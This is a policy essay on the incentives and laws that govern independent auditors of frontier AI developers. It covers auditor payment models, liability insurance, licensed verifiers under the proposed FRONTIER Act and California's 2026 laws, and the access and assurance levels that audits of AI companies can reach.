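If companies pay auditors for leniency, a government might reward auditors for finding danger. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) shows how such rewards can go wrong. Its model has 50 auditors, 50 AI companies, and a government that cannot tell good auditors from poor ones. A good auditor spends 1 unit more on tools and staff than it earns from its clients, and has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. A poor auditor breaks even and never catches an unsafe company.

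The companies see which kind of auditor they face before they choose whether to work safely. Skipping safety work makes a company faster and more likely to reach the market first, but it risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. A company caught skipping safety work by an auditor has to slow down, in the main version to half the speed of a safe company. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when it faces a good auditor.

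The government has 1.2 to spend on each auditor for every company it audits. It can pay this as a bounty for catching an unsafe company, which Bova et al. call an adversarial incentive. With what they call a vigilant incentive, it pays every auditor in advance and takes the money back if an unsafe company gets past. Their formulas give the following profits for an auditor:

| How the companies behave | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Vigilant, good auditor | Vigilant, poor auditor |
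|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row explains the main result. A good auditor deters companies from working unsafely, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses 1. The vigilant payment rewards it for this deterrence, while a poor auditor has to return the money.

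In the simulations, auditors and companies occasionally try a new strategy, and others copy it if it earns more. Bova et al. focus on cases where society would want companies to work safely but they would not do so by themselves. With bounties, auditors remain poor at auditing and companies stay unsafe. With vigilant payments, many auditors become good ones and deter unsafe work. Not all do, because once companies are safe whatever the auditor does, a poor auditor earns more than a good one (top row of the table). Auditors then become careless, and unsafe companies return.

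The benefits of paying auditors weaken when the model has 10 AI companies instead of 50, although having only 10 auditors makes no difference. This is a concern for frontier AI, which has few companies.

The vigilant payment also depends on how often the government learns about dangers that auditors miss. If it learns about all of them, the payment only has to exceed 1, the extra cost of being a good auditor. If it learns about one in ten, a poor auditor keeps the payment nine times out of ten, so the payment has to exceed 10 to make good auditing worthwhile. The government could learn about even fewer of the dangers that might stay hidden in a model for years.

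Bova et al. warn that bounties also tempt auditors to exaggerate, and that a rating system could do the same if it favoured auditors who reported the most unsafe behaviour. The accuracy bonuses in Gujarat avoided this problem because auditors earned them for matching the back-check, whether the plant was clean or dirty.

### Assigning auditors to a few AI companies

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, enough to assign them at random. Suppose instead that there are six AI developers and three organizations able to audit them. Each developer would then draw the same auditor about one year in three, and would remember how the last audit went. But it couldn't reward the auditor for a good report with another contract. In the example at the start, the auditor would lose nothing by filing a truthful bad report, instead of losing 36, and even a small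 chance of exposure would make a false report the worse choice.

Most of this benefit comes from taking the choice away from the client, so it would remain even if a public body appointed the only qualified auditor. Drawing at random, even from just three names, adds some protection against the public body, which might otherwise favour a lenient auditor under political pressure.

Conflicts of interest can make a small group of auditors even smaller, however. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some skilled assessors may come from AI companies and still hold shares they cannot yet sell. Others may hope to work for a company they are assessing. If two of the three auditors have such ties to a developer, only the third can be drawn. Random assignment also does not remove the hope of a future job, which may matter more to an individual evaluator than the next contract matters to her employer.

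An auditor also needs time to understand a developer's systems, and replacing the auditor every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and her colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. A single three-year term that neither the auditor nor the developer could extend would probably be long enough to learn the systems, and the auditor would have no renewal to hope for.

Koivula and Tlaie also recommend rotating auditors, citing the British rules for listed companies. Rotation limits what an auditor can earn from one client. If the client could stay for only two more years in the example, a truthful bad report would cost the auditor about 7 instead of 36. But the auditor then has to find other clients, and clients that want leniency will look for an auditor known for it. Gujarat already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet auditors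 still falsely passed 29% of readings. Rotation seems to add little as long as clients choose the next auditor.

Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, AI companies would pay into a pooled fund instead of paying their assessors directly. Each would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie put at $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Anthropic has endorsed pooling the money. The contributions would pay for a fair amount of work. For comparison, AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes independent AI audits, was trying to raise $13 million for 14 staff and two years of work, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit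 institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

The Gujarat experiment does not show how well an industry fund would work, because the researchers raised the money for the fund themselves. AI companies are rivals, but they all benefit from lenient auditors, and if their contributions are voluntary, they can jointly threaten to stop paying. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. Relying on donations does not entirely avoid conflicts of interest. AVERI's donors include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that could gain business if AI companies needed audits to get insurance. These donations are not evidence that the donors influence AVERI's work, but critics of its findings will mention them.

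Even if someone else pays, an evaluator still needs access to the developer's systems, which the developer can refuse. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, said on Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She wondered what they avoid saying as a result. Her account is second-hand, and she has sponsored bills on AI auditors, but omission is a more likely problem than outright falsehood. An evaluator can write an entirely true report that leaves out the finding that would end the relationship. A pooled fund would not change this unless developers had to give access to whichever auditor the fund sent.

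More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking companies to let evaluators control what they write and to give several groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff. If several groups examine the same model, each knows that another may report what it leaves out. This would help even without a change in who pays, though less if all the groups fear losing future access.

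### Back-checks and penalties for AI auditors

Back-checks should work better for AI than for pollution in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the auditor tested, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests on that copy without telling the auditor which ones. It would soon discover if the auditor had skipped tests or misreported results.

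Finding the second team is harder. The Gujarat study used colleges that never audited its plants, so they had no reason to protect the auditors or please the plants. With only three AI auditors, each would check a rival that might soon check it. Government testers such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute could do the work without needing a developer's fees, but CAISI's leaders answer to politicians who may want a particular model released.

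Back-checks also cannot find a danger that both teams miss. If both use a test that fails to bring out a dangerous ability, their results will match. Bonuses for accuracy could make this worse, because an auditor who invented a better test might lose the bonus for finding something the back-check did not. A sensible scheme would investigate such a disagreement before deciding who was wrong.

Fining auditors for dangers they miss would strengthen the vigilant incentive in Bova et al.'s model, and they think this may be justified when most of the harm falls on outsiders. But an auditor with a few million dollars cannot pay for a catastrophe, and raising the fine above what it can pay makes no difference. Fining auditors for missed dangers but not for false alarms would also encourage them to find fault with safe models. Bova et al. accept that auditors may refuse to enter a market where one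 missed danger could ruin them.

### Making insurers pay for a bad assessment

LawAI proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer has the money to pay for at least some of the harm a developer causes, and would lose its own money if it relied on a careless assessment. It would therefore want an honest auditor, and could make an audit a condition of cover.

The halting example shows why this is attractive. There, safety work costing 10 reduced the expected harm from 30 to 2. If the developer had to insure all of the harm at a fair price, the work would cut its premium by 28. It would do the work to save money, and the government would not have to threaten a halt that nobody believed. Liability law could have the same effect without insurance, but a developer that would go bankrupt in a disaster has less reason to worry about the full cost.

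In this example, the insurance must cover at least 36% of the expected harm for safety work to save the developer more than it costs. If the policy covers only a tenth, the developer spends 10 on safety work to cut its premium by 2.8. The insurer must also be able to tell whether the developer did the safety work, or it will charge the same premium either way.

Insurance against a rare catastrophe is hard to price. Suppose a disaster would cause harm of 3,000, and experts put the chance of one in a given year anywhere between 0.1% and 5%. A fair premium could be anything from 3 to 150. Experience would narrow this range very slowly, because ten years without a disaster would be almost certain at 0.1% and still about 60% likely at 5%.

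Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a national database of AI incidents to supply the missing figures on how often losses occur and how large they are. The database would help insurers estimate losses from common failures, but it would contain few catastrophes.

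Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is more optimistic about insurance reducing catastrophes than small accidents. He works for the AI Underwriting Company, which would probably benefit from compulsory insurance, although he states that it did not fund the research. He accepts that insurers usually leave the market when a risk is both new and catastrophic, as they did for early nuclear power and for terrorism after September 2001. But once governments pushed them to offer cover, they worked to model the risks. Trout also cites studies in which insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, but sometimes made frequent minor pollution worse.

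Tanks leak often enough for insurers to learn which ones are likely to leak. An AI insurer would also have a financial reason to judge the risk accurately, but it would have to study the models themselves, which is the same work an auditor does and just as hard.

It also doesn't entirely remove the problem of choice, because a developer can shop for a lenient insurer as it would for a lenient auditor. The insurer eventually pays for its leniency, but perhaps not soon enough to matter to the person who sold the policy. If the chance of a disaster is 1% a year, an underwriter who stays in the job for five years has a 95% chance of leaving before one happens. Trout notes that underwriters may underprice slow-developing risks for this reason. Liability insurers can also save money by helping clients avoid blame instead of harm, for example by advising them to keep fewer records. Such an insurer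 might tell its AI auditor to examine a model carefully but record as little as possible.

Trout therefore proposes compulsory cover, only for catastrophes, from a single specialized insurer instead of competing ones. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, owned by the AI developers, who would share its losses. Each developer would then have a financial reason to object if another took large risks. The German inspection bodies known as TÜV are a precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure boilers, as Koivula and Tlaie describe. Such an association could pay for a boiler explosion, but the losses from an AI catastrophe might exceed everything the developers own. The developers would then have little reason to care how much larger the losses were.

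Covering large losses requires capital set aside in advance. An article on LawAI's website explains that volatile losses force insurers to hold larger reserves, which limits how much risk they can accept. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds as another source of capital. Investors would put cash into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose some or all of the cash if a defined disaster occurred. The money would be available even if the developer went out of business. Investors would still need a reliable assessment of the model, and somebody would have to define the disaster precisely before one had ever occurred.

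CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers, similar to the one for nuclear accidents. This would make insurance easier to obtain, but it would weaken the incentive to prevent harm. If the government paid for everything above the first 300 of a loss of 3,000, the insurer would bear only a tenth of the loss, and in the halting example the developer would again skip the safety work.

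A backstop would also bring back the problem that insurance was supposed to avoid. If developers need insurance to release a model and no insurer will cover it, the insurers have in effect halted the release. The government would then face the same choice between a harm of 30 and a loss of 40, and could allow the release by waiving the requirement or providing the cover itself.

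## Laws that license private verifiers

A legislature can also decide who may work as an AI auditor, instead of leaving that choice to developers or insurers. It can license auditors, require developers to hire one, and revoke the licences of those that do the job badly. California enacted a voluntary version of this system in September 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make it compulsory for the largest AI companies.

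### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. In their plan, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Every company must hire a licensed regulator but may choose which one. A regulator whose clients miss the targets loses its licence.

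The argument for these laws starts from the claim that governments cannot write technical rules fast enough. When the FRONTIER Act appeared, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for private verification, said that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law (Fathom, 2026). That seems right, but a government that cannot judge AI models may also struggle to judge the people who test them. Before licensing a verifier under the Act, an official would have to find "every element" of its plan adequate. This is still easier than testing every model, since there would be only a few plans to read.

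Hadfield and Clark also assume that a government can recognize a good outcome without knowing how to produce it. This works for car accidents, which happen every day, but AI catastrophes are so rare that a careless private regulator could keep its licence for years through luck.

Competition is supposed to make private regulators better and cheaper, but if developers prefer leniency, regulators will compete to be lenient, as many client-paid auditors have done. Hadfield and Clark rely on the licence to prevent this, because a lenient regulator's clients would eventually miss the government's targets and the regulator could lose its licence. Their case for competition therefore depends on how well the government measures outcomes.

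Finally, the government must be willing to revoke a licence. Suppose that only two organizations can assess the most capable models and one of them does poor work. Revoking its licence would leave its clients without a verifier until the other could take them on, and the law might forbid them to operate in the meantime. The government might therefore give the verifier another chance. If the verifier expected this, the threat to revoke its licence would be less credible, for the same reason as the threat to halt a model.

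Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed a voluntary scheme in 2025. Developers certified by a licensed private body would be protected from lawsuits over what customers did with their models. He expected developers to accept supervision in return for more predictable liability.

However, this protection can make a lenient certificate more valuable to a developer. Suppose the developer in the halting example would face an extra 15 in expected damages if it skipped the safety work. It would do the work, which costs only 10. But if a lenient verifier would certify the model without the work, and the certificate removed the extra damages, the developer could skip the work and save the 10. The expected harm to the public would then stay at 30 instead of falling to 2. Ball answers that the government could revoke the verifier's licence, but this again requires somebody to notice the poor work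 and act on it.

### An industry-run regulator like FINRA

American brokerage firms pay for a private regulator but cannot choose it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

When an industry has a single regulator, firms cannot shop for a more lenient one. A brokerage firm that dislikes FINRA's inspectors cannot hire others. The industry can still press for weaker rules as a group, so FINRA's board has more public members than industry members. Firms also have some reason to want strict rules, because one dishonest broker can make customers distrust the rest. American nuclear operators founded their own inspection body in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, partly because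 another accident anywhere could have threatened all of them.

AI developers might support strict inspections for the same reason, but there are very few of them, and they are racing one another. If an AI regulator had six members paying equal shares, each would provide a sixth of its budget, whereas FINRA would lose little of its budget if one average firm left. The six could also write rules that kept new competitors out, which might make the regulator look strict without making anybody safer.

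FINRA's record is mixed even in an industry with plenty of members. Its own 2009 review found that it had missed several chances to uncover a multibillion-dollar fraud run by the financier Allen Stanford. Its powers also have legal limits. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. An industry body that tried to halt an AI model might likewise need a federal official to confirm the order, and the president can now dismiss most such officials at will.

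### Two checks in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act combines an ordinary company audit with Hadfield and Clark's licensed verifiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four other sponsors on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees the same day. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the bill might become part of a larger package that could reach a vote in December.

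A developer's duties would depend on its size, and the larger developers would also have all the duties of the smaller ones.

| Developer | Threshold | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year |
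| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | Retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs and write most of the regulations. She could raise the thresholds in the table but not lower them. If dangerous models became cheap to train, a small developer could release one without hiring an auditor or an IVO unless Congress changed the law.

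The annual auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. The auditor needs no licence, but neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The IVO instead judges whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are good enough. Its work covers models that the company uses only internally, which matters because an unreleased model can also escape control.

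The company would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. The IVO would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not hold back the official report while it negotiated over the wording. If new evidence undermined an earlier report, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplement.

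The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce an IVO's findings. Reproducing findings in this way would resemble the back-checks on Gujarat's pollution auditors. But the bill doesn't require such checks or require a different IVO to do them, and an IVO that expected to check its own work would have little reason to fear the check.

The company chooses its IVO. The bill leaves conflicts of interest and funding details to regulations, and it has no rule on how an engagement ends. A company could apparently respond to a bad report by replacing its IVO with another licensed one. The Under Secretary would already have the report, so the company could not suppress the finding. But it could still hope for a more favorable report six months later, and other IVOs would see that a bad report had lost their competitor the contract.

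Regulations could reduce this risk by fixing the length of each engagement. A weaker option would be to require a company to explain publicly why it changed its IVO. Companies listed on American stock exchanges already have to disclose a change of auditor, and the departing auditor must state whether it agrees with the company's account.

### A standard that an unsafe model can pass

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Only certain incidents count as catastrophic risks, such as a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. The incident must also threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

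The unsafe model in the halting example would pass this test because its benefits are worth 40 and its expected harm is 30. An honest IVO would have to call the safeguards acceptable, although the company could have reduced the harm by 28 with safety work that cost 10. The IVO would make the same comparison that leads the government to release the model, so it would lack the different priorities that make a delegate useful.

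A better test would be whether more safety work would prevent more harm than it cost. The developer would fail this test, because more work would prevent 28 in harm and cost 10. The Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and assessments, which might force developers to do some of the missing work, but she could not change the definition.

The definition also gives developers a reason to exaggerate the benefits of their models. If a company persuaded its IVO that the benefits were worth 60, an expected harm of 50 would become acceptable. IVOs would probably know more about testing models for danger than about forecasting medical discoveries or economic growth. Deciding how much danger to accept for such benefits also depends largely on values, so politicians are better suited to it than IVOs.

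### From an adverse finding to a halt

If an IVO finds that a company's safeguards are inadequate but does not think a catastrophe is imminent, it recommends repairs. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO then has seven days to state whether this is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion.

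The company could face a fine of up to $1 million a day if it failed to hire an IVO, refused it access or did not file these documents. The section on IVOs sets no penalty for rejecting the recommended repairs. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might cover companies that reject repairs. But the phrase appears among the rules for licensing IVOs, so it could refer to corrective action by IVOs instead. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more power to make companies repair weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

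If the IVO concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill defines "imminent" only as "present or impending", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that might help somebody build a weapon two years from now.

The Secretary may then issue a provisional order to suspend or restrict the model. He must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but he can skip this if the danger is too immediate. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but must make a new finding each time.

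A company that ignored an order could face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately broke it could go to prison for up to ten years. A lawsuit would not automatically suspend the order, and courts could not normally review a provisional order until the final one was issued. These rules should help a Secretary who wants to stop a model, because the halt would take effect before the company could spend months in court.

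The official who receives a referral under the bill can decline to act on it. The bill sets no deadline for his answer and does not require him to explain a refusal. He must consult the Under Secretary when he makes a finding, but he doesn't need her agreement. He must notify Congress within three days of issuing an order, but not when he declines to issue one. American courts also seldom review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

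The bill makes these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so no other federal official, including the president, could impose such a restriction. The president could replace a reluctant Secretary with someone willing to act, but he could also dismiss a Secretary who wanted a halt.

In the halting example, the developer does the safety work only if it expects a halt with a probability above 40%. Suppose the IVO has a 90% chance of finding the danger and an 80% chance of then calling it imminent. If the Secretary acts on one referral in five, the chance of a halt is

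0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.144.

The developer skips the work, and would do it only if the Secretary acted on more than 56% of referrals. Even a perfect independent verification organization (IVO) could not make up for a Secretary who acts on only a fifth of them. If the Secretary weighs a harm of 30 against a loss of 40, he may not act at all.

The referral has some value even if the Secretary ignores it. State attorneys general can opt in to receive IVO reports and referrals, so a few officials outside the president's control would know of the warning. People injured by the model could use the report as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Even with no chance of a halt, the developer would do the safety work if the report raised its other expected losses by more than 10. An increase that large is plausible for a danger that would lead to lawsuits soon, but less plausible for a catastrophe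 that might bankrupt the company.

A simple amendment would give the Secretary a week to answer each referral and make him publish his reasons for refusing, with sensitive details removed. This would make inaction politically damaging, much as Lohmann's override penalizes a government that overrules its central banker. A stronger amendment would halt the model automatically for ten days unless the Secretary lifted the halt. He would then have to act to keep the model running, but a private firm's mistake could stop a safe product. Developers would probably also challenge the amendment in court as an unlawful transfer of public power to a private body.

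### Too many small warnings

An IVO can lose its licence under the FRONTIER Act if its plan was misleading, it departs from the plan in a way that impairs its work, its methods become obsolete, it loses its independence from the AI industry, or it fails to meet its other duties. It can also lose its licence if a model it verified fails to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless it identified the weakness, recommended an adequate repair, and can show that the model failed because the company didn't make the repair.

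Without this exception, an honest IVO could lose its licence because a client ignored its advice. But the exception also rewards an IVO for mentioning everything that might go wrong. Take the auditor from the earlier example, whose four clients are worth 180 in future business. Suppose that adding one more weakness to a report annoys the client and costs the auditor 0.5. The auditor still gains by listing it if leaving it out carries even a 0.3% risk of losing the licence. If there are 100 possible weaknesses and each carries a 1% risk, the auditor will list all of them, though only about one is likely to matter.

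A serious warning, by contrast, may lose the IVO its client. In the earlier example, a truthful bad report had an expected cost of 36, a fifth of the value of all four clients. An IVO that thought silence carried a 10% risk of losing its licence would rather say nothing. It would do even better to describe the dangerous weakness in mild language as number 63 on the list, because it would probably keep the client and could later point out that it had identified the problem.

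IVOs therefore seem to have an incentive to warn too much about small problems and too little about large ones. The duty to refer an imminent risk within 72 hours partly counters this incentive, since breaking it is a ground for revocation. But the duty begins only when the IVO "determines" that the risk is imminent, so an IVO that would rather not know can avoid the duty by not reaching that conclusion.

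The wording of the exception limits the problem somewhat. A vague remark that safeguards could improve would not save an IVO's licence, because the IVO must have identified the relevant failure and proposed a repair that would have worked. The Under Secretary could go further by requiring IVOs to rank the weaknesses and attach a probability to each. A second team could then test a sample. If an IVO gave a 50% probability to 40 weaknesses and the second team found only two of them, the IVO would be exaggerating. For weaknesses that a test can reveal, this check would expose exaggeration before a catastrophe occurs.

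The licence matters even more because IVOs would face few other penalties. The bill protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except when their willful misconduct kills or seriously injures someone. It forbids them to knowingly misrepresent the facts but sets no fine for doing so. Some protection makes sense, because few firms would assess frontier models if one mistake could cost them billions. But this protection removes the financial pressure that LawAI hoped to create by making insurers pay for careless assessments.

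### California's voluntary system

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that the industry should not "grade its own homework", but neither law requires developers to hire an outside assessor.

An early version of SB 813 was closer to Ball's proposal. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, for three years at a time. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over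 harm. A lenient audit can therefore still help a developer, but less than the original certificate would have.

Under the final law, California's Government Operations Agency will designate IVOs that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for ending a designation, and these must take account of conflicts of interest, misrepresentations, poor records and doubts about competence. The law does not list missed dangers separately, so California's IVOs have less to fear from missing a major danger than federal ones would, and less reason to fill their reports with minor warnings.

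AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must first register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry, a way for people to report misconduct, and protection for whistleblowers inside audit firms. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a client while working on its audit. An earlier version also banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped that rule. An auditor who hopes to work for a frontier developer can therefore give it a favorable report and apply for a job as soon as the audit ends.

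| | Who chooses and pays | Who can end the work | Who receives the findings | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The developer | The developer; the bill sets no limit | The developer, with redacted copies for officials and the public | Fines if the developer broke its own framework |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | The developer | The developer; the Under Secretary can also revoke the licence | The developer and the Under Secretary at once, with a redacted copy for the public | A request for repairs, or a referral that the Commerce Secretary may ignore |
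| California AB 1405 | The company that wants an audit | The company; the state can also remove the auditor from the registry | The company | No penalty for the company under this law |
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an IVO | The company; the state can also end the designation | The company; the state receives only a yearly report on the IVO's methods, funding and governance | A court may take the audit into account |

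The developer chooses the verifier under every law in the table, so none of them adopts the main reform in the Gujarat experiment. The FRONTIER Act does more than the California laws to get bad findings to the government, whereas the California laws mostly regulate who may call themselves an auditor. Those rules could still be useful later, because a state that wants to make audits compulsory first needs to know which auditors are competent, and that is easier to find out before developers are under pressure to hire one.

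A voluntary audit might also become hard to refuse. If insurers, large customers and courts start to expect one, they may suspect that a developer without an audit is hiding something. This is more likely for risks that customers bear themselves than for risks to other people.

Newsom moved towards a stronger system nine days after signing the laws. His executive order brought forward the deadline for publishing the IVO criteria from January 2028 to May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). He also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether IVOs should work inside frontier developers and check their safety frameworks, and whether the government should verify a "kill switch" for frontier models. These are only proposals to study, and California would probably need another law to impose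 most of them on unwilling companies.

### Federal preemption

Congress could block such a law before California passes it. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names three frontier AI safety laws as the intended targets: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

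SB 813 and AB 1405 would probably survive in their present form, because they regulate auditors and do not require developers to hire them. A later California law requiring developers to admit an IVO to their offices would almost certainly fall, as would a state rule requiring an outside certificate before a model's release. The bill does not expressly forbid a state from halting a dangerous model on its own evidence, but a state that could not order an audit would struggle to gather that evidence. Saxena reported that a June draft of the wider legislative package would also have blocked, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models.

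A single national standard has advantages. Developers would not have to give several auditors the same information in different forms, and the few experts available could spend more time testing models. States can also make poor rules about risks that cross their borders. But a single standard makes oversight depend more on the federal officials who apply it, and the president can dismiss them.

Timing makes this worse, because the bill sets no delay for the ban on state laws but gives large developers up to a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. The duty to retain an IVO would begin only a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one that could take on a client. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026 and she took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, that duty would begin in mid-2028 at the earliest. If she never licensed an IVO, the duty would never begin,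 and the states could not impose a substitute. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state law in force until the federal duty that replaced it took effect.

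## What auditors may see and what they may publish

An auditor with secure pay and tenure can still miss an unsafe AI model, because the developer usually decides what the auditor may examine, when it may start and what it may publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that access to non-public information usually depends on private contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. Developers also publish long reports about their own models, but these can still omit important facts. Anthropic's chief executive has admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

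### Depth of access, editorial control and continuity

Depth of access means how far into the company an auditor can look. With access to outputs only, often called black-box access, the auditor sends requests to the model and reads the answers, as a customer would. With access to model internals (white-box access), it can also examine the numbers that training has set and what happens inside the model as it works. Gray-box access gives the auditor some of this. An auditor with access to staff and records can interview engineers and read incident reports, which may be the only way to learn that managers ignored a warning or that the company uses a more dangerous model internally. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he told Krywko,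 in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

Editorial control is the power to decide what the report contains and when it comes out. Continuity means the auditor keeps watching instead of visiting once.

Both depth of access and editorial control matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault. If the fault exists, an auditor who sees only the model's outputs would find it 30% of the time, and one who also sees internals, staff and records would find it 80% of the time. A clean report from the first auditor lowers the chance of a fault to about 15%, and one from the second to about 5%.

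Now suppose the developer can block the second auditor's report. It blocks every bad report, along with 30% of the clean ones because they contain trade secrets. If no report appears, the chance of a fault is about 42%, so a missing report is a bad sign. But if the developer blocks 90% of clean reports, the chance is only 21%, and outsiders learn almost nothing from a missing report. A developer that often blocks clean reports can therefore hide a bad one among them. Outsiders must also know that an audit took place, or they won't notice that the report is missing.

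### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check a developer's safety claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Their audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. A model that passes every test can still cause harm if poor security lets someone steal it.

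The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What an outsider could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | A particular system has the properties the auditor reports, if the company's information was right |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | The company as a whole manages its risks as the auditor describes, unless it deceived the auditor |
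| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, across more of the company | The same, with less room for error or concealment |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception | The company did not hide anything that would change the conclusion |

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They think every frontier developer should start there and the leading companies should soon move up to AAL-2. The two highest levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. At AAL-2, outsiders would still have to trust that the company had not deceived its auditor. This seriously limits how believable an audit can make a developer's promise, because a developer that breaks its promise has good reason to hide it.

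The proposed safeguards for independence include public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Auditors would choose their own measures and could widen an audit if they found something unexpected. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives would receive the full report, while the public might get only a summary. Regulators would see the full version only "in some cases", so in others the company could be the only one besides the auditor to know all the findings.

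Every conclusion would also state the conditions under which it held, and would lapse when those conditions changed, because a model update can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. A company would need automated monitoring to detect these changes between full audits.

Many of the proposal's contributors work for organizations that could carry out these audits or benefit from them, such as METR, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. They know what auditors can realistically do, but they also stand to gain from more auditing.

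### Tests for governments to run themselves

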